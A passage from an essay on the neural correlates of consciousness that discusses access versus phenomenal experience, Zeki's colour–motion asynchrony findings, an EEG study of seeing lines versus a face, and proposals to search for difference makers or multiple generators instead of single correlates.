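Block has since changed his mind about the neural basis of access. Sergent and colleagues found that when people heard vowels without having to report them, the late brain activity did not include prefrontal areas involved in executive control. They called this smaller network the global playground. In 2024, Block argued that the playground is a better candidate than the workspace for the basis of access, because it excludes the processes people use to decide on a report and make it.

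This helps anyone looking for the access NCC, since it removes some of that NCC's consequences. But the recordings locate the network only roughly, and Block warns that its activity might reflect thinking about the sounds.

The change also complicates the 2007 argument, in which Block treated working memory and the workspace as the same system and attributed its small capacity to prefrontal control. If access depends on a network without those control areas, the four-item limit may apply to holding and reporting items rather than to access. Researchers would need to measure the playground's capacity to show that experience overflows it.

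Mudrik and colleagues also separate access from report. They treat phenomenal content and access as two conditions for consciousness, not two types of it. On their account, experience can overflow report, because language and memory limit what people can say, but it can't overflow access. Sensory theories would explain what gives an experience its particular character, and cognitive theories would explain how its content becomes conscious. Mudrik and colleagues compare these two kinds of theory to two rival theories of colour vision that turned out to describe successive stages of the same process.

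In a 2026 letter, *In defense of a distinction*, Phillips replies that Block's claim survives the change of wording. One can still ask whether there is something it is like to be in a state whose content is unavailable for reasoning and report. Phillips calls the proposal "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace", and argues that people who think such states are experienced have no reason to accept a definition that rules this out.

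Phillips also argues that the new distinction is an old one with borrowed names. The old distinction is between the core NCC, which gives an experience its particular character, and the rest of the total NCC, which makes it conscious at all. Block's distinction is different, because he thinks a state can have everything it needs to be an experience and still lack access. I think Phillips is right. If Mudrik and colleagues are correct about the brain, sensory activity and access are two parts of one correlate, but they need evidence that sensory activity without access produces no experience.

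## Other reasons to expect several correlates

Block proposes two correlates for a single percept. The phenomenal NCC makes the percept an experience, and the access NCC makes its content available to other systems. Other researchers expect several correlates for reasons unrelated to access. The table distinguishes four such claims from Block's.

| What would have its own correlate | Example | How this differs from Block's claim |
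|---|---|---|
| Each content | Seeing red and seeing motion | Block accepts this, but it doesn't give any one percept two correlates |
| Each level of a content | Seeing some lines and seeing that they form a face | People can experience both levels and have access to both |
| Being conscious at all | Being awake instead of in dreamless sleep | This concerns no particular content |
| Each alternative basis of one experience | Seeing the same letter by means of either of two neural systems | Each system would produce the experience, whereas the access NCC is the basis of access |

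A supporter of global workspace theory could accept all four and still reject Block's claim, provided that each correlate of an experience included broadcasting.

Being conscious at all may have more than one correlate. Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, distinguish global states such as alert wakefulness, dreaming and light sedation from the condition of simply being conscious, which all these states share. Koch and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the correlate of simply being conscious is the full set of correlates for all possible contents. Klein and colleagues object that it is more likely to be whatever those correlates have in common. The full set would include the correlates of pain and of hearing music, and a person can be conscious without either.

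### Colour and motion

In his microconsciousness theory, the neurobiologist Semir Zeki proposes that seeing consists of many separate consciousnesses, one for each attribute, such as colour or direction of motion. The brain processes these attributes in different areas, with V4 specialised for colour and MT/V5 for motion. In *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain* (2015), Zeki argues that activity at each stage of each pathway can become conscious without further processing elsewhere.

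One of Zeki's arguments is that if an early stage only prepared signals for a later one, its results would not be perceived, which would be wasteful. This argument is weak because V1 cells respond to stripes too fine for anyone to see, and Zeki notes that invisible motion can affect activity in MT/V5. His evidence from timing is more direct.

In 1997, Moutoussis and Zeki showed people a pattern that kept changing between red and green and between upward and downward motion. They varied the delay between the two kinds of change and asked which colour went with which direction. People matched each colour with the motion from about 100 milliseconds earlier. Moutoussis and Zeki concluded that people perceive colour sooner than motion. Zeki now estimates that people perceive colour about 80 milliseconds before motion and 40 milliseconds before orientation.

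Suppose, for example, that each colour and each direction lasts 300 milliseconds, and that the colour changes halfway through each direction. Green is then on the screen for 150 milliseconds of upward motion and then 150 of downward motion. If people perceive colour 80 milliseconds sooner than motion, they will see green with upward motion for 230 milliseconds and with downward motion for only 70. They will say that the pattern moves up when it is green, although on the screen it moves both ways equally.

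The illusion is well established. Moutoussis (2012), in *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention*, cites ten later papers that confirm it. In one of them, Arnold and colleagues tested the illusion without a matching task. They showed people a rotating pattern that changed colour and direction, then a still one. If the rotating pattern was red when it turned clockwise, a still red pattern afterwards seemed to turn anticlockwise. This after-effect showed the same lag between colour and motion, so the illusion probably doesn't come from the way people choose their answers.

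The main objection is that people may perceive colour and motion at the same time but misjudge when each changed. Nishida and Johnston proposed this, and Arstila (2015) describes their proposal in *Defense of the brain time view* but rejects their arguments for it. Nishida and Johnston think a separate mechanism judges when events happened. This mechanism needs to compare only two moments to detect a colour change, but three to detect a reversal of direction, because it must compare one change of position with the next. When they made the position jump and the colour drift gradually, the illusion reversed. They also found that people reacted equally quickly to colour and motion.

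Moutoussis replies that people also mismatch colour and orientation, both of which change in a single step. Lo and Zeki (2014), in *Perceptual asynchrony for motion*, found a lag even within motion. When dots on one side alternated between moving up and moving down, and dots on the other side alternated between moving up and moving right, people perceived the second pair of directions sooner. The two displays had the same temporal structure, so the difference between jumps and reversals can't explain this lag.

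But the same result weakens the argument for microconsciousness. The same visual areas process both displays, so a lag doesn't show that two attributes have correlates in different areas. Zeki accepts that cells within MT/V5 may become conscious at different times. If every such difference marked a separate consciousness, there would be no obvious limit to the number of consciousnesses.

The cause is still disputed. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, notes that under all the competing accounts, people pair colours with earlier motion. He takes this and similar errors as evidence that the brain has to combine features it has processed separately, which Scholte and de Haan (2025) denied. Separate processing makes separate correlates for colour and motion plausible, but microconsciousness theory also requires the experiences of colour and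 motion to be independent.

*Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* rejects this independence. It holds that people can see a diffuse colour without any form, but can't consciously see a form until the brain has filled in its surface with some colour or shade, even the wrong one.

Ordinary experience also seems unified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) gives the example of a driver at a red light who feels the warm steering wheel, hears a song and thinks that it's a good day, all apparently as parts of one whole. Zeki suggests that the brain combines visual attributes outside the visual areas, and only after people have perceived them. The combined experience would then presumably need its own correlate, which the timing experiments don't identify.

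### Seeing lines and seeing a face

People can also experience the same picture at different levels. Bachmann (2025), in *Context‐Sensitive Conscious Interpretation and Layer‐5 Pyramidal Neurons in Multistable Perception*, proposes one correlate for features becoming conscious and another for interpreting them as an object. In an ambiguous drawing, for example, the lines stay the same while the object they seem to show changes. Bachmann thinks the interpretation adds to the experience of the features without replacing it. He suggests the VAN as a sign of the first correlate and the P3b as a sign of the second, but acknowledges that most experiments have not separated the two.

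Hense, Peters and colleagues designed an experiment to do so, which they report in *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness*. Participants counted how often large black rectangles crossed the middle of a screen. Short black lines filled the background and changed every second. On 100 of the 1,500 trials, 32 lighter lines also appeared for 300 milliseconds and together formed a face. All participants saw the same display and did the same task, for which the lines were irrelevant. They differed in what they knew beforehand:

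- One group knew nothing about the lighter lines. The analysis included 32 people from this group, none of whom noticed the lines.
- A second group had practised spotting the lines in an arrangement that didn't form a face. The analysis included 23 of them, who saw the lines but no face.
- A third group had learned to recognise the face with the help of a clearer drawing. The analysis included 30 of them, who saw the face.

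The researchers waited until the experiment had ended to ask people what they had seen. For each person, they subtracted the EEG response on 100 similar trials without the lighter lines from the response on trials with them, then compared the groups.

| Comparison | More negative voltage | More positive voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Lines compared with no awareness | 190–315 ms, at the back of the head | No reliable difference |
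| Face compared with no awareness | 194–350 ms, over a wider area on both sides | 350–448 ms and 475–600 ms |
| Face compared with lines | 233–350 ms, towards the back on the right | 381–463 ms and 479–549 ms |

The two positive differences in the face group appeared over central and parietal sites, the later one further back. They didn't have the shape of a P3b, and the groups didn't differ reliably at the electrode where the P3b is usually largest. This counts against Bachmann's suggestion that the P3b is a sign of interpretation. The negative differences fit his idea that interpretation adds to the experience of features, because the face group showed a negativity at the back of the head like the one in the lines group, and another on the right.

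The negativity in the face group may have lasted longer than it appears from the table, because Hense and colleagues looked for negative differences only up to 350 milliseconds in their main analysis. They found no reliable difference in how clearly the two aware groups said they had seen the stimulus, although the face group's average rating was higher, at 7.0 out of 10 compared with 6.1.

A more serious limitation is that each person belonged to only one group, so the groups differed in what they knew and expected as well as in what they saw. Of the 127 people recruited, the researchers excluded 21 because what they perceived did not match their group, 11 because they remembered fewer than five appearances of the lines or the face, and 10 for technical reasons or poor data. As a result, the people left in the aware groups may have been unusually good at noticing things.

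Attention may also have differed between the groups. The face group's counts were off by 13 per cent on average and the unaware group's by 9 per cent, perhaps because the face was distracting. Counting accuracy didn't explain the differences in voltage, but a face could attract attention without affecting the count. Testing the same people with several figures, after teaching them to recognise only some, would remove many of these differences between the groups.

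Seeing lines and seeing a face are different experiences, so the definition of the NCC already allows them to have different correlates. The experiment doesn't separate experience from access, because people in both aware groups had enough access to describe what they had seen afterwards. Hense and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for treating awareness of simple features as phenomenal consciousness and awareness of objects as access.

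The later positive voltages could still reflect access. Hense and colleagues suggest that they may come from the global playground that Sergent and colleagues proposed, from feedback that stabilises an ambiguous image, or from the emotional importance of faces. If they come from the global playground, people who saw the face differed from those who saw only lines in access as well as in experience.

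### Three assumptions about the neural basis

Dividing consciousness into contents and levels still leaves one correlate for each experience. Klein and colleagues question this picture too. They compare it to a Lite-Brite, a toy in which children push coloured pegs into a light box to make a picture. Each peg determines the colour at one point, whatever the other pegs are doing, and a brighter bulb affects them all in the same way. According to Klein and colleagues, the search for NCCs relies on three similar assumptions:

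- Autonomy: whether neural activity produces an experience doesn't depend on what else the person is experiencing.
- Uniqueness: each type of experience depends on a single neural element, once the general background conditions are in place.
- Uniformity: a change in global state, such as falling asleep and dreaming, affects all experiences alike and doesn't change which activity goes with which experience.

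Their examples show how these assumptions could fail. Someone might feel a suffocating paranoia only if they have taken marijuana and believe the police are at the door. Autonomy and uniformity would both fail, because the belief has this effect only in the global state marijuana produces. Uniqueness would fail if activity in one area determined whether a person saw a face or a house, and activity in another determined whether they saw a face or an arm.

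Klein and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't assume the brain doesn't work like this, though they don't claim to have shown that it does. They also argue that experiments designed to find one correlate per experience are unlikely to reveal such interactions.

### Looking for difference makers

They propose to look for difference makers instead of correlates. A neural variable R is a difference maker for an aspect of experience E if changing R would change E while everything else relevant stayed fixed:

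R₁ rather than R₂ → E₁ rather than E₂

For example, the brain may represent a face as a combination of many features, spread across one population of cells. Changing the combination in one way could make the face look older, and changing it in another could make it look heavier. A researcher who looked only for a correlate would record which pattern goes with which face. Klein and colleagues would also want to know which change in the pattern alters which part of the experience.

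Klein and colleagues hope that a catalogue of difference makers will lead to a theory of consciousness, just as a similar catalogue led to a theory in genetics. Researchers name some fruit-fly genes after eye colours, but nobody expects such a gene to produce a coloured eye by itself. The name describes the effect of changing the gene while the rest of the genome stays the same. After cataloguing many such effects, biologists could explain them with a theory of DNA and chromosomes.

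A defender of the NCC can reply that uniqueness isn't part of the definition. Michel and Lau (2020), in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*, describe NCCs as minimal difference makers that are together sufficient to make a mental state conscious. Like Chalmers, they don't require an NCC to be necessary for an experience, since slightly different groups of neurons could produce the same one.

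Researchers can also use the clause about background conditions to accommodate exceptions to autonomy and uniformity. If activity in some area produces an experience only when the person is awake, or only alongside another experience, they can count wakefulness or the other experience as a background condition. But if every experience needed its own list of conditions, the distinction between the core NCC and its background would become much less useful.

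Klein and colleagues expect such replies, and argue that any version of the NCC that fits actual practice will turn out to be a difference maker under another name. Michel and Lau's description largely supports this argument, so the disagreement is more about which experiments to do than about the definition.

Looking for difference makers also doesn't solve the problem of prerequisites. It excludes most consequences, but attention is a difference maker, and so is a banana, which can affect whether someone sees yellow. Klein and colleagues consider restricting the search to activity that constitutes the experience, but this would bring back Miller's problem of telling constitution from causation. They prefer to include all difference makers and give more weight to those with specific and reliable effects. For example, V4 is more informative than the banana because colour experience should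 follow activity in V4 more closely.

Defenders of the NCC can add a similar requirement. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* points out that almost any two variables correlate to some degree, so a correlate should also help explain important properties of the experience. The test of whether neural patterns preserve the similarities between colours is an example.

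### Two systems for the same experience

Kirkeby-Hinrup, Fink and Overgaard (2025) suggest in *The multiple generator hypothesis of consciousness* that the brain may contain several generators, each able to produce conscious experience without the others. The generators might all work on the same principle, as mechanical and digital clocks both depend on a regular rhythm, or on different principles, as friction and combustion both produce heat. Recurrent processing theory could already count as a theory of several generators that share one principle, because it allows each sensory system to produce its own experiences.

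Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues start from the fact that all the leading theories have some experimental support. If several theories are right about different generators, nobody has to explain away the evidence for the others. But we would expect the same pattern if only one theory were right and the evidence for its rivals came from prerequisites and consequences. The support for rival theories is therefore consistent with several generators but doesn't make them much more likely.

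People with Riddoch syndrome are blind because of damage to V1 but can still consciously see fast motion, though only crudely. In the undamaged brain, signals about slow motion reach MT/V5 through V1 after about 60 milliseconds, while signals about fast motion bypass V1 and arrive after about 30. Zeki concludes that MT/V5 can support an experience of motion without sending feedback to V1.

Whether this is an alternative basis depends on what the usual one is. If activity in MT/V5 is the whole core correlate, these patients have the usual basis and have lost only one of its inputs. If the correlate normally includes an exchange between MT/V5 and V1, as Block suggested, their experience of motion has a different basis. But their brains may have reorganised after the damage, and their impoverished experience may not be the same as normal vision.

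### Effects on the search for what conditions share

Several bases would cause trouble for any method that keeps only the activity common to all conditions. Comparing routes to awareness would reject two systems, A and B, if each produced the experience of seeing a letter on only one route. It could also leave a consequence in their place. Using P for prerequisites and K for consequences, the differences between seen and unseen trials would be:

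D₁ = P₁ + A + K

D₂ = P₂ + B + K

If the prerequisites don't overlap, the two routes share only K.

Mixing the systems within one condition would also be misleading. Suppose A produces the experience on half of the seen trials and B produces it on the other half. Averaged over trials, A and B would each show half of their full difference between seen and unseen trials, while K, the consequence, would show all of it. K would therefore follow the experience more closely than either correlate.

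A combined code could make the method fail even if each experience had only one basis. In Klein and colleagues' example, one area distinguishes faces from houses and another distinguishes faces from arms. If a researcher compared faces with houses, then faces with arms, and kept only the areas that showed a difference both times, they would discard both areas.

Researchers could instead test whether at least one of two candidates, A and B, is active on every trial where people see the letter, and neither is active on any trial where they don't. But 20 candidates form 190 possible pairs, so some pairs could fit by chance, and researchers would have to repeat the test on new data. Disabling A and B separately and then together would provide stronger evidence. If people still saw the letter with either one disabled, but not with both disabled, A and B could be alternative bases for the experience,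 or alternative prerequisites for a correlate elsewhere.
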